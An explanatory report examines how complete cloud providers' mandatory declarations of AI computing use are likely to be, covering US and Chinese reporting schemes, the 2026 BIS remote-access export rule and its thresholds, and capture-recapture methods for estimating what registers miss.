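# How complete are mandatory declarations of computing use by cloud providers?

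## What cloud providers are asked to declare, and why

A compute-use declaration is a report that a cloud provider or data-centre operator files with a public authority about its AI chips, its customers, or the computing those customers used. "Compute" means the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, or an amount of it. Several governments have proposed such declarations, and some have begun to require parts of them, because the most capable models need so much computing that few places can host the work. An authority that collected all the declarations would, in principle, have a register of where the chips are, who rents them and which projects use large numbers of them.

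Whether such a register would be complete is an open question, because nobody has yet checked a full register of computing use for gaps. The evidence has to come from the most similar records, which are the EU's database of data centres and the public registers of government contracts. What counts as a gap depends on what providers must declare.

### How the chips reach the customer

AI developers train their models on specialised chips, usually thousands of them wired together in one building. Up to five parties can be involved in supplying and using a chip: its owner, a data-centre operator, a cloud provider, a reseller and the final customer. The data-centre operator supplies the building, power and cooling. If it supplies only these, and tenants bring and run their own servers, the arrangement is called colocation. The cloud provider rents out the servers remotely, under a model called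 infrastructure as a service, in which the customer decides what to run. The provider usually bills by the chip-hour, one chip for one hour, so a developer that takes 1,000 chips for 30 days buys 720,000 chip-hours. A reseller may buy chip-hours in bulk and resell them under its own name.

One company can also play most of these parts at once. Google and Meta run their own data centres and develop their own models, and a company that uses its own chips generates no invoices for that use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest case for making providers keep records for regulators, still counts such firms as compute providers, so that nobody can escape a duty by labelling its use internal.

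In a longer supply chain, each company has only part of the information. A colocation operator knows its tenant and how much electricity the tenant draws, but may know nothing about the tenant's own clients. The cloud provider knows the account holder, the number of chips and the hours used. If the account holder is a reseller, the reseller has the record of who trained the model. An authority that collects declarations from only one of these companies misses what the others know.

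### Why governments look to providers

The alternative is to ask AI developers directly, but Heim and colleagues doubt that this is enough, since developers have growing incentives to obscure their results. Providers are easier to watch because their hardware is physical and countable, a few firms do most of the large-scale provision, and each firm typically serves several developers. They also already keep much of the information for billing and for managing their machines. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider could probably use this data to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and to add up the computing each consumed. It would need access to the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

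Keeping a record and filing it are separate duties. Heim and colleagues think providers should often hold their records internally, hand them over only when the law gives an authority grounds to ask, and report proactively only in cases such as a very large training run. This approach protects confidentiality, but it also means that no central register exists for most customers and that an authority learns whether a record exists only when it asks for it.

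Export control was a second motive. American rules barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced US chips, but for some years those companies appeared free to rent time on the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips in that period, as data centres there began to sell computing into China. Customs records of a chip shipment to Malaysia would show the Malaysian importer but not the Chinese company renting the chips, which would appear only on the data centre's customer list.

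One objection to mandatory reporting is that customers may not want a government to know what they are building. Heim and colleagues concede that officials could misuse or overextend reporting powers, and they propose limiting the duty to the few corporations that work at the frontier. Another objection is that AI work would move to countries with laxer oversight. Their response to this is less complete. They say the scheme depends on many countries adopting it, and they leave the legal detail to others.

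### Four kinds of declaration

Proposals tend to run together four different things that a provider might declare.

A declaration of facilities lists each building's location, operator, number of racks and power supply. An authority could use it to estimate how much computing a country could house and to decide where to send an inspector. But racks can hold ordinary web servers as well as AI chips, so a facility record alone gives little information about AI.

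A declaration of chips lists the number, type and owner of the processors at a site. An authority could use this to work out the largest job the site could handle, and could compare the total number of declared chips with sales or import figures. It would still not know whether the chips were in use, or by whom.

Customer declarations identify who is using the computing. They rely on what banks call a know-your-customer check, in which the provider must establish who a client is and who owns or controls it. An authority could use the declarations to see that a firm barred from buying chips is renting them, or to trace an incident back to a company.

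The fourth kind of declaration covers large workloads, especially training runs. Providers must usually declare a workload when it exceeds a set number of arithmetic operations. This declaration is the closest to what AI regulators care about and the hardest to get right, because the provider must measure the computation, recognise it as training, and add up the parts if a customer has spread it over several accounts. If a developer splits a run between two providers, each can measure only its own part.

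### The American scheme of 2023 to 2025

The United States came closest to requiring the last three kinds together. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and its reporting thresholds were provisional. Companies had to report any model they trained, or meant to train, with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second.

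A training run could cross the 10^26-operation threshold on a cluster below the threshold for reporting clusters. A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical peak, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A cluster one tenth that size would need 116 days at peak, and longer in practice. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, so the run would have been recorded only if the developer reported it.

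In January 2024 the Commerce Department sent selected companies a mandatory survey, and by September it had initial answers from major developers and providers. That January it also proposed a rule that would have required American sellers of infrastructure as a service to run a Customer Identification Program for their foreign customers, and to report when a foreign customer trained a highly capable model. The rule would not have covered American customers. In March, Heim and colleagues argued that providers should also record and validate domestic customers once their use reached frontier scale, since a dangerous model could as easily come from an American company.

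The third piece was a September 2024 proposal to turn the one-off survey into a regular reporting requirement. According to the law firm WSGR, it would have covered any US person that, within six months, planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second and links faster than 300 gigabits per second, as well as any that had already done so. Such a company would have notified Commerce by email and then had 30 days to answer a questionnaire. The expected questions covered hardware capacity, cluster ownership, cybersecurity, the protection of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) and safety test results. The company would then have filed quarterly updates. If it stopped all such activity, it would still have had to confirm each quarter, for seven more quarters, that it had nothing new to report.

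Requiring nil returns is the best feature of the design for completeness, because without them an authority cannot tell a company with nothing to declare from one that has stopped declaring.

Commerce expected between zero and 15 companies to meet the criteria. A list that short is easy to check by hand, but if one of 15 companies failed to report, the gap would be about 7 per cent by count and could be far more by capacity. The list also would not have shown who was renting. The likely topics that WSGR sets out do not include a list of a provider's customers, so the names would have had to come from the January proposal, which covered only foreign customers.

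President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. That removed the order that had called for the quarterly reports. The customer-identification proposal also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers, which the revocation left in place. But Commerce had not made either proposal final, so at the time of the revocation neither one required cloud providers to identify their customers.

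### What is in force in December 2026

The new American duties come from export controls. Under a rule that Commerce released in November 2026, US-headquartered companies that receive advanced chips in five countries must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Exporters must also keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule covers chips abroad, so a company that trains a model in Texas on chips it bought there has nothing to file under it. The EU requires larger data centres to report to a database built around energy use, and Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets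 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

China has gone furthest towards a central register, though its register is of computing centres. *上海市经济信息化委关于开展2024年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025), issued in January by Shanghai's commission for the economy and information technology (上海市经济和信息化委员会), passed on a ministry order that operators register every computing centre above 100 standard racks in a national online system. A standard rack here means 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts, low enough to include sites far smaller than those that train leading models.

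A broader census, ordered by three national bodies, followed within months. In April the same commission, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2025), told telecoms, cloud and data-centre companies to declare facilities that were built, under construction or planned as of midnight on 31 March. The notice lists investment, computing capacity, the number of chips and the share made in China, racks and how full they are, design energy efficiency and the share of green power. The list covers both facilities and chips in one form, but does not mention customers or workloads.

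A census goes out of date, and in January 2026 the industry ministry ordered automated monitoring instead. China Electronics News' *工信部全面开展算力态势感知自动化监测工作* (2026) gives the aim as "one ledger" of the country's computing resources, with data quality checks and coverage of all 31 provincial-level regions and the key computing companies by the end of the year. By September the regional platforms were connected. The Xinhua report *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (周, 2026) lists uncertainty about the stock of resources among the problems the system was meant to solve, which suggests that earlier counts had not settled the matter. The report gives no figure for the share of facilities now connected, and linking the regional platforms does not mean that every data centre in a region is on its platform.

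A second national platform, for trials of a shared computing network, monitors 1,129 facilities and can direct work to 110,000 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second), according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The same report puts China's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the two figures count the same kinds of machine, which is not certain, the platform can schedule about 7 per cent of that capacity.

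This reporting is meant to match the supply of computing with demand. A policy document translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the national monitoring and scheduling platform as a way to use computing resources efficiently. Some reporting in Shanghai is also voluntary. The city's data bureau and telecoms regulator, 上海市数据局、上海市通信管理局 (2026), invited suppliers to join a local platform on condition that they provide data on the type and scale of their resources. The Chinese documents therefore confirm a central register of capacity, with some live monitoring of how that capacity runs, but not a register of which customers used how much computing or for what.

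### Complete, accurate, public

A register is complete if every facility, customer or workload that the rules cover has a record in it, and accurate if the records are true. If 90 out of 100 data centres report their chips correctly and the other ten report nothing, the register is accurate but incomplete. It would be complete but inaccurate if all 100 reported and half of them used last year's numbers.

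Pressure for accurate declarations can also make them less complete. Under the Shanghai census notice, each company is responsible for the truth of its figures, and bad data will be traced and punished. This should discourage companies from inventing figures, but it may also discourage them from filing rough but useful estimates. Companies generally may not change figures once they have filed them, so an honest mistake found later stays in the register.

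The Shanghai notice forbids companies to leak or sell the census data. There are decent reasons for secrecy, since a list of where the chips are and who rents them would interest thieves and competitors as much as regulators. Commerce asked in 2024 for comments on how it should store the data it collected. But secrecy also means that only the authority running a register can check whether it is complete, and that authority has an interest in the answer.

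## How completeness is measured

To measure how complete its register is, an authority divides the number of declarations it has received by the number of facilities, chips or customers that should be registered. It can count the declarations, but it has to estimate the second number from other evidence because some facilities, chips or customers have not been declared.

A measure of completeness also has to specify what it counts. *The completeness of national hip and knee replacement registers* (French, Deere and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 registers, three of which used "coverage" and "completeness" interchangeably. The paper uses coverage for the share of hospitals that take part and completeness for the share of operations that reach the register, since a participating hospital can still leave operations out. A cloud provider could similarly declare its largest data centre while omitting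 the rest. A coverage figure for computing therefore means little without a stated unit.

### One register, five scores

In a hypothetical country, the law requires every data centre with AI chips to file a form each quarter. The country has 160 of these data centres, and 120 have filed. Those 120 hold 900,000 of the country's estimated 1,000,000 AI chips, and their operators can name the final customer for 720,000 of them. Each form has ten required fields, and 1,140 of the 1,200 fields on the 120 forms hold a valid answer. The deadline is 30 days after the quarter ends, and 102 forms arrived on time.

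| Measure | Formula | In the example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by count | declared facilities ÷ all facilities under the duty | 120 ÷ 160 | 75% |
| Coverage by capacity | declared chips ÷ all chips under the duty | 900,000 ÷ 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Field completeness | required fields with a valid answer ÷ required fields on the forms filed | 1,140 ÷ 1,200 | 95% |
| Identification rate | declared chips with a known final customer ÷ declared chips | 720,000 ÷ 900,000 | 80% |
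| Timeliness | forms that arrived by the deadline ÷ forms due | 102 ÷ 160 | 64% |

An official could quote 95 per cent or 64 per cent for the same register and be right both times.

The two coverage figures differ because the missing facilities are small. The 40 that did not file average 2,500 chips each, against 7,500 for those that did. Coverage could easily be lower by capacity than by count. If 152 facilities filed and the missing eight held 50,000 chips each, coverage would be 95 per cent by count and 60 per cent by capacity. Eurostat's *ESS Guidelines for the Implementation of the ESS Quality and Performance Indicators* (2014), written for the EU's statistical offices, give one formula for missing responses that covers both measures. Each unit gets a weight. For a simple count the weight is 1, and for a weighted rate it is a measure of size, such as a firm's turnover. For computing,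 the obvious weight is the number of chips, but that treats old and new chips as equal. A better weight is total processing performance (TPP), the score that US export controls give to a chip's computing power, added up over all the chips at a site.

Capacity is the more useful measure for an authority worried about very large training runs, but the average does not show how concentrated the undeclared capacity is. The 100,000 undeclared chips could be spread over 40 small sites, or 60,000 of them could be in one building.

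The total of 1,000,000 chips needs a separate source, such as a running balance of chips made, imported and retired. A poorly chosen source can give impossible results. The joint register for England and Wales once divided its operations by the number of implants that hospitals had bought that year. French and colleagues found that this gave completeness above 100 per cent when hospitals had stockpiled implants. Chips can also be stockpiled, so dividing by a year's purchases could cause the same error.

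Double counting inflates the top of the fraction. If a colocation operator and its tenant both declare the same 50,000 chips, the register holds only 850,000 different chips, and coverage by capacity is 85 per cent. Double counting can also hide omissions. According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), a follow-up survey put the net error in the US household population at 0.24 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the census had missed 5.8 per cent of people, including 3.5 per cent of non-Hispanic white people and 10.5 per cent of Hispanic people. Duplicates, other wrong entries and people the Census Bureau had filled in by statistical estimate made up 5.6 per cent of its records and nearly cancelled out the omissions. A chip total that agrees with import figures could likewise hide uneven omissions offset by duplicates.

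The customer identification rate covers only declared chips, so it has to be multiplied by coverage to give the share of all computing that is both declared and identified. In the example, 90 per cent of the chips are in the register and 80 per cent of those have a known customer, so that share is 72 per cent. Of the other 28 per cent, 18 percentage points are registered chips with no named customer and 10 are chips that nobody declared. The authority can reduce the first group by writing to providers it already knows, but it has to find the undeclared sites to reduce the second.

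Measured completeness also depends on the definition of a known customer. If 200,000 of the 720,000 identified chips are in the names of resellers, the authority knows the final user of only 520,000, or 52 per cent of all computing.

Eurostat divides timeliness into time lag, the time from the end of the period the data describe to their release, and punctuality, the gap between the promised and actual release dates. A punctual declaration can still arrive too late to be useful. A cluster at the 2023 American reporting threshold could complete a 10^26-operation run in under 12 days. If the run began on the first day of a quarter, an operator filing on the 30-day deadline would report it more than 100 days after it ended.

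Coverage also depends on when it is measured. The invented register has 64 per cent of its forms at the deadline and 75 per cent once the late ones arrive. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* estimated that a registry in north-west England had captured 59 per cent of cancers, compared with 59 to 95 per cent in Ontario. But the English researchers measured coverage eight months after the year in question, and the Canadians six years after.

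### Forms that nobody filed

Field completeness is the easiest of these scores to calculate because it uses only data already in the register. *Data quality monitoring and surveillance system evaluation* (Brazil, Ciancio and colleagues, 2014), a handbook for Europe's disease-control agency, calls it internal completeness and distinguishes it from external completeness, the share of real cases that reach the system. In the European HIV data for 2009, the patient's age was present in 99 per cent of records and the stage of the disease in 35 per cent. These figures show which questions doctors skip, but because they cover only reported cases, they don't show how many patients went unreported.

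An unfiled form adds no blank fields, so a register's field completeness can rise when fewer operators file. Suppose the 20 operators who struggle most with the invented form filled in only 160 of their 200 fields. If they stop filing, the remaining 100 forms contain 980 valid answers out of 1,000. Field completeness rises from 95 to 98 per cent, while coverage by count falls from 75 to 62.5 per cent.

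The handbook also distinguishes underreporting, where a doctor diagnoses a disease but does not report it, from under-ascertainment, where nobody diagnoses it. As with under-ascertainment, a provider that never recognises a customer's workload as a training run does not know it has anything to declare.

Exemptions further complicate the denominator. When Eurostat calculates data completeness for the offices that supply the figures, it leaves out the cells they have permission not to provide, but for the people who use the figures it counts every relevant cell. If the invented law exempted another 40 facilities with AI chips, the register would cover 75 per cent of the facilities that must be declared and 60 per cent of all facilities with AI chips. Anyone who wants to know where the chips are needs the 60 per cent figure.

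### Estimating what two lists both missed

The example so far assumes there are 160 facilities. In practice, an authority could estimate that number using a second list. Suppose researchers who have not seen the register compile their own list of data centres from satellite images and planning files. They find 80, of which 60 are also in the register.

So the register contains 60 of the 80 facilities that the researchers found, or 75 per cent. If it does equally well with the facilities they did not find, its 120 entries are 75 per cent of the total, and the total is 160. In general:

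estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both

which here is 120 × 80 ÷ 60 = 160. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count animals they cannot see all at once, by marking one catch, releasing it and checking how many of the next catch carry a mark. Hence the name capture-recapture. The formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, and *Counting the uncounted* (2026) traces its first publication to Petersen in 1896.

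| | On the independent list | Not on it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not in the register | 20 | 20 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 80 | 160 |

The only estimate in the table is the number of facilities on neither list. Merging the lists would give 140 facilities and coverage of 86 per cent, which is too high unless the two lists together include every facility. French and colleagues compared merging with capture-recapture on Norway's joint register. For repeat hip operations, merging gave completeness of 90.8 per cent and capture-recapture gave 87.5 per cent. For first-time hip replacements, which both Norwegian lists recorded almost fully, the figures were 97.0 and 96.8 per cent.

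The simple formula tends to overshoot when the lists are short. Chapman's correction adds one to each number and takes one off the result:

(121 × 81) ÷ 61 − 1 ≈ 159.7

The correction barely changes the estimate in the example, but it comes with a formula for the margin of error, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 146 to 174 facilities. Allowing only for chance, coverage by count could therefore be between 69 and 82 per cent. A shorter second list would make the estimate much less precise. If the researchers had found only eight facilities, six of them in the register, the simple estimate would still be 160, but the upper end of the interval would be above 200.

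Government statistical agencies have long used this method. After each recent census, the U.S. Census Bureau (2021) has run a separate survey in a sample of areas, matched it with the census, and sorted people by whether they appeared only in the census, only in the survey, or in both.

Health researchers have also used it to test a legal duty to report. In Catalonia doctors must report every suspected case of hepatitis A. *Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) compares the 547 confirmed cases that doctors reported between 2011 and 2015 with 216 from a voluntary laboratory system. Since 105 cases were on both lists, the paper estimates a total of 1,121. The mandatory register captured 48.8 per cent of that total, and the two lists together 58.7 per cent. The main causes of underreporting it lists include doctors not knowing of the duty or not seeing why it mattered.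 Data-centre operators have lawyers, so they may do better, but a legal duty alone does not guarantee a complete register.

### What the method assumes

Carmona and colleagues set out four conditions: the population does not change while the lists are being made, researchers can tell when two entries are the same case, every case has the same chance of getting onto a list, and the lists are independent of each other.

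For data centres, the first condition means that both lists must describe the same date. A register for March, for example, will correctly omit a facility that opened in May.

Matching is harder because an operator may file under a subsidiary's name while the planning file shows the landlord's. If the researchers overlook six of the 60 true matches, the estimate rises from 160 to 178 and the register's estimated coverage falls to 67.5 per cent. Missed matches therefore make a register look less complete than it is, while false matches make it look more complete. The Census Bureau has names, ages and addresses to work with, but in 2020 it still could not determine, for 5.6 per cent of the people in its survey, whether they were in the census.

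Wrong entries on the independent list also make the register look less complete than it is. If ten of the 20 unregistered buildings turn out to hold ordinary web servers, the estimated total falls to 140 and coverage rises to 86 per cent.

Large facilities are more likely than small ones to get onto a list, because they are easier to spot and their operators are more likely to have a compliance department. One remedy is to estimate the numbers of large and small facilities separately. Suppose the register has 80 large sites, the researchers found 55, and 50 are on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 88 large sites. For small sites the numbers are 40, 25 and 10, which gives an estimated total of 100. The same lists now give a total of 188 facilities instead of 160, and coverage falls to 64 per cent.

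The hepatitis figures show the same pattern. Doctors reported an estimated 77 per cent of cases in children under 15 and 26 per cent of those in older patients. Adding the paper's separate estimates for the two groups gives about 1,350 cases, well above the unadjusted total of 1,121. The paper's statistical adjustment for age and other traits left the total at 1,120, so the size of the correction depends on the method.

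### When operators avoid both lists

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for a register of computing. It requires that being on one list does not change a facility's chance of being on the other. An operator who hides from the authority has reason to hide from researchers too, and may use a shell company for the planning application, lease an existing building or keep its name off the gate. Both lists then consist mainly of facilities whose operators are not hiding, so they overlap more than they would by chance. The larger overlap lowers the estimated total and makes the register look more complete than it is.

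In the table of 160 facilities, 80 are on the independent list, and among these, registered facilities outnumber unregistered ones by three to one. If the two lists are statistically independent, the same ratio holds among the facilities the researchers missed, so the 60 registered ones imply 20 unregistered ones. If the ratio among the missed facilities is half as high, at 1.5 to one, 40 are on neither list, the total is 180 and coverage is 67 per cent. If it is a quarter as high, 80 are on neither list, the total is 220 and coverage is 55 per cent. The two lists are the same in all three cases, so comparing them cannot show which ratio is correct.

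Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, call the identifying assumption untestable because the data contain nothing about cases that appear on no list. Two models can fit the listed cases equally well, yet their estimates of the unlisted cases can differ by any amount.

Some studies report a test of whether their sources are independent. Carmona and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.99 between doctors' and laboratories' reports, where 1 means independence, and took it as confirmation. But the calculation uses the 463 cases estimated to be missing from both lists, and they had obtained that number by assuming independence, so the ratio would have been close to 1 even if the two sources were not independent.

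Independence depends on how the lists are built. The Census Bureau keeps its survey operationally separate from the census and sends staff to make a new list of addresses in the sample areas, so that a house missing from the census address file can still turn up in the survey. *Legionnaires’ disease*, a Belgian study of notification in Wallonia, could not establish that its lists were independent, because the second list came from microbiologists who also had a duty to declare cases. The paper warns that the two lists may be linked, which would lead it to overestimate completeness. An authority would run the same risk if it checked its register of chips against another form that the same operators have to file, such as an energy return, because operators who ignore one form may well ignore the other.

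Lists can also be negatively dependent, so that a site on one is less likely to be on the other. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes lists that tend to capture people in different regions. If a register is strongest in big cities and the researchers search mostly rural land, the overlap will be small, the estimated total will be too high, and the register will look less complete than it is. With data centres the opposite error seems more likely, since secrecy tends to keep the same sites off every list.

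### What extra lists add

With a third list, researchers can check whether the other two are related. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, a study of breast cancer, used three sources and estimated totals of 958, 814 and 766 cases from the three possible pairs. The highest figure came from pairing case-review meetings with a screening programme. Among patients on the third list, those in one of these two sources were less likely to be in the other. The researchers merged the two, compared the merged list with the third source and estimated 803 cases.

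Adding another list can also reveal cases that the others missed, which can greatly lower a register's score. Countries have a legal duty to report tularemia, a bacterial disease of hares and rabbits, to the World Organisation for Animal Health. *Sensitivity of an international notification system for wildlife diseases* (Fanelli, Awada and colleagues, 2022) compared the organisation's register, which held 84 events from North America and Europe, with two alert services that collect early outbreak reports. This gave an estimated total of 93 events, so the register scored 90 per cent. Adding events from scientific papers raised the estimate to 120 and lowered the score to 70 per cent.

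The two alert services matched each other perfectly, so the second added almost nothing. Two commercial directories of data centres that copied from each other would have the same problem. The study's log-linear model allows for such links by including terms for pairs of lists that overlap more or less than independent lists would. But researchers must choose which terms to include, and a version that fitted the tularemia data almost as well estimated 156 events, with a very wide margin of error. If that total were right, the register would be 54 per cent complete.

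Estimating how many cases appear on none of the lists requires an assumption, however many lists there are. With three or more lists, the usual assumption is that no statistical interaction involves all of them at once. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that this assumption becomes hard to interpret with more than three lists. It also describes an alternative, which is to measure the traits that affect whether a case is listed, such as size, and assume that the lists are independent among cases with the same traits.

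The choice of assumption can matter more than the number of lists. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues reanalysed four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war in 1999, which together named 4,400 people. Under the usual assumption about all four lists, they estimated 16,941 deaths. When they instead assumed that two of the lists, both compiled from refugee interviews, were independent, they estimated 9,691. They preferred the second assumption because they could justify it by how and where the interviewers had worked.

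They then varied that assumption. One organisation had chosen where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so the victims it recorded might have been more likely to appear on the other list. Allowing for a moderate link of this kind raised the estimate to 12,942. They advise against publishing an estimate when nobody can defend any assumption.

An authority in that position could still calculate an upper limit on coverage without assuming that the two lists are independent. In the invented country, the lists together name 140 facilities. If the matches are right and every site falls under the duty to declare, the register covers at most 86 per cent of facilities by count.

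## Who has to file, and who falls outside the rules

A register can lack records even when every company obeys the law, because the law may not require them. In the invented country, for example, 40 facilities are exempt.

Rules leave companies out by setting a minimum size, stopping at a border, defining "provider" narrowly or exempting particular uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, does nearly all of this in one rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an "interim final" rule, so companies have to comply while BIS is still collecting comments.

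Under the rule, a company needs a licence from BIS to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran, according to *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a law-firm briefing by Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney. BIS receives no applications from operators that have no restricted customers. A few provisions also require reports, but BIS did not set out to build a general register.

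### Size thresholds

The licence requirement starts when a data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The threshold in H100s is:

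12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore rent 757 H100s to restricted companies without a licence (11,984,824 TPP) but not 758 (12,000,656 TPP). Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, at 334 of Nvidia's B200s or 223 of its B300s, according to National Law Review.

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. Developers commonly train in 16-bit arithmetic, where the speed in trillions of operations per second is TPP divided by 16, so 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than four years at that speed. To finish one in 100 days, with chips averaging 40 per cent of their peak, a developer would need about 29,000 H100s. To get that many without a licence, a restricted company would have to rent 757 from each of 39 data centres.

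BIS anticipated this sort of splitting. The 12 million TPP can come from one site or from several "linked" data centres, whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that operators cannot avoid the rule by spreading capacity over several sites. That is right for one operator with a connected network. If 39 unrelated operators each rent 757 chips to the same customer, the customer would have to connect the sites to train one model on them, which might make them linked, but each operator would know only about its own chips.

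The threshold also applies to the capacity a customer rents, regardless of how long they rent it. A restricted company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold while using about 6.1 million chip-hours, but one that rents 1,000 H100s for a week exceeds it with only 168,000. An authority that relied on the threshold to track restricted companies' computing use would therefore identify the smaller user and miss the larger one.

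It is unclear whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists this among the questions that BIS left open. Suppose ten unconnected Chinese companies each rent 757 H100s at the same site. If BIS counts them together, the site provides about 120 million TPP, ten times the threshold, and needs a licence. If BIS counts each customer separately, the site doesn't need one. The rule's wording favours counting them together, since it refers to access provided to "companies" in the plural, but an operator could read it the other way in good faith and leave a very large site out of BIS's records.

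An older control covers some sites below 12 million TPP. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) reports that, in the preamble to the new rule, BIS says its 2023 restrictions already applied where a restricted company was the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing. If a site with 1,000 H100s rents 700 to a restricted company, the site is below the new threshold, but the older control applies because the customer has 70 per cent of the computing. If the same customer rents 700 H100s at a site with 10,000, neither control applies.

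### Territory

The licence requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. National Law Review points out that it does not reach computing that customers rent from data centres in the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. A company with a Chinese parent could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the requirement, though other American laws might still apply. The customer-identification proposal of January 2024 would have covered that gap, but Commerce never finalised it.

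Outside the United States, the rule applies to American chips and servers, including those built into foreign products. It doesn't cover computing on hardware outside US export law. That part of the world's computing will grow as China builds more of its own chips, and no American rule about chip exports can require anyone to report it.

The rule's reach abroad could also be challenged in court. In 2009 BIS advised that export controls did not cover providing computing power remotely, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Legal 500 notes that BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) infers that BIS seemed to think it needed a change in the law. If a court agreed that it did, licence applications for rented computing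 could stop, along with the records they produce.

The rule is stricter in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies need a licence to send advanced chips to these countries, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. If the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, no licence is needed, but a monthly report is required.

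Lawyers differ on who has to file. Katten says the duty falls on the American recipient. Legal 500 and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) put it on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor, meaning the company that sends or hands over the chips. An American cloud company that ships servers to its own data centre in Thailand would be both exporter and recipient. If it buys the servers from a Thai distributor, however, the distributor would have to file under the second reading. A delivery could easily go unreported if each company believes the other is responsible.

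The report is due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, it must name the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users, and state the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS should therefore know about a delivery within about five weeks, much sooner than under the quarterly scheme in the previous section's example.

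These reports would give BIS a good record of new American-held chips in five countries, but not the total, because they leave out chips that arrived before 19 November 2026. They also would not normally show who is renting the chips, because an end user in export law is usually whoever receives the hardware. BIS calls a renter a "remote end user" in the preamble, so it could interpret the reporting field more widely, but a company reporting a delivery of servers is unlikely to attach its customer list.

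Other countries have no equivalent. An operator in Frankfurt could install 100,000 advanced chips, rent them all to European companies and never appear in a licence application or a monthly report.

### Who counts as a provider

A law that applies to "cloud providers" has to define them, and the definition decides who files. The November rule largely avoids having to do this by attaching its duties to the hardware, so they fall on the companies that supply the chips and on whoever possesses them later. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not even define "remote access". If a data centre starts renting to restricted companies two years after its chips arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer, and the operator needs a licence even if the chips have not moved.

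This approach leaves out many companies that run their own chips. For example, a pharmaceutical company that trains models in its own data centre in Germany gives no outside customers access to its chips. The supplier must check who uses the site, but BIS gets no record. Google, Meta and other large developers also run their own data centres, which widens the gap.

BIS already requires a licence to send chips to a restricted company that would run them itself. The harder case is an unrestricted company that trains a model on its own chips for a restricted one. BIS's preamble covers a data centre whose unrestricted customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them or supplies it with models. Whether the preamble also applies when the data centre and the customer are the same company is less clear.

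In colocation, the servers normally belong to the tenant, so the licensing duty would fall on the tenant rather than the landlord. Suppose a tenant keeps 300 H100s in each of three buildings with different landlords, connects them and rents all 900 to a restricted company. The total is 14.2 million TPP, which is above the threshold, but each landlord sees only 4.7 million, and only the tenant can add them up. If a law required declarations from landlords alone, all three could file correct forms without anyone declaring a site above the threshold.

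The rule goes further on resellers than most proposals for customer checks. It covers computing that a restricted company gets through an intermediary, and the preamble extends this to the three kinds of model work described above. For example, a data centre in Brazil might rent 2,000 H100s to a reseller in Singapore, which rents 800 of them to a company with a parent in Shanghai. The data centre's direct customer is unrestricted, but the 800 chips still exceed the threshold.

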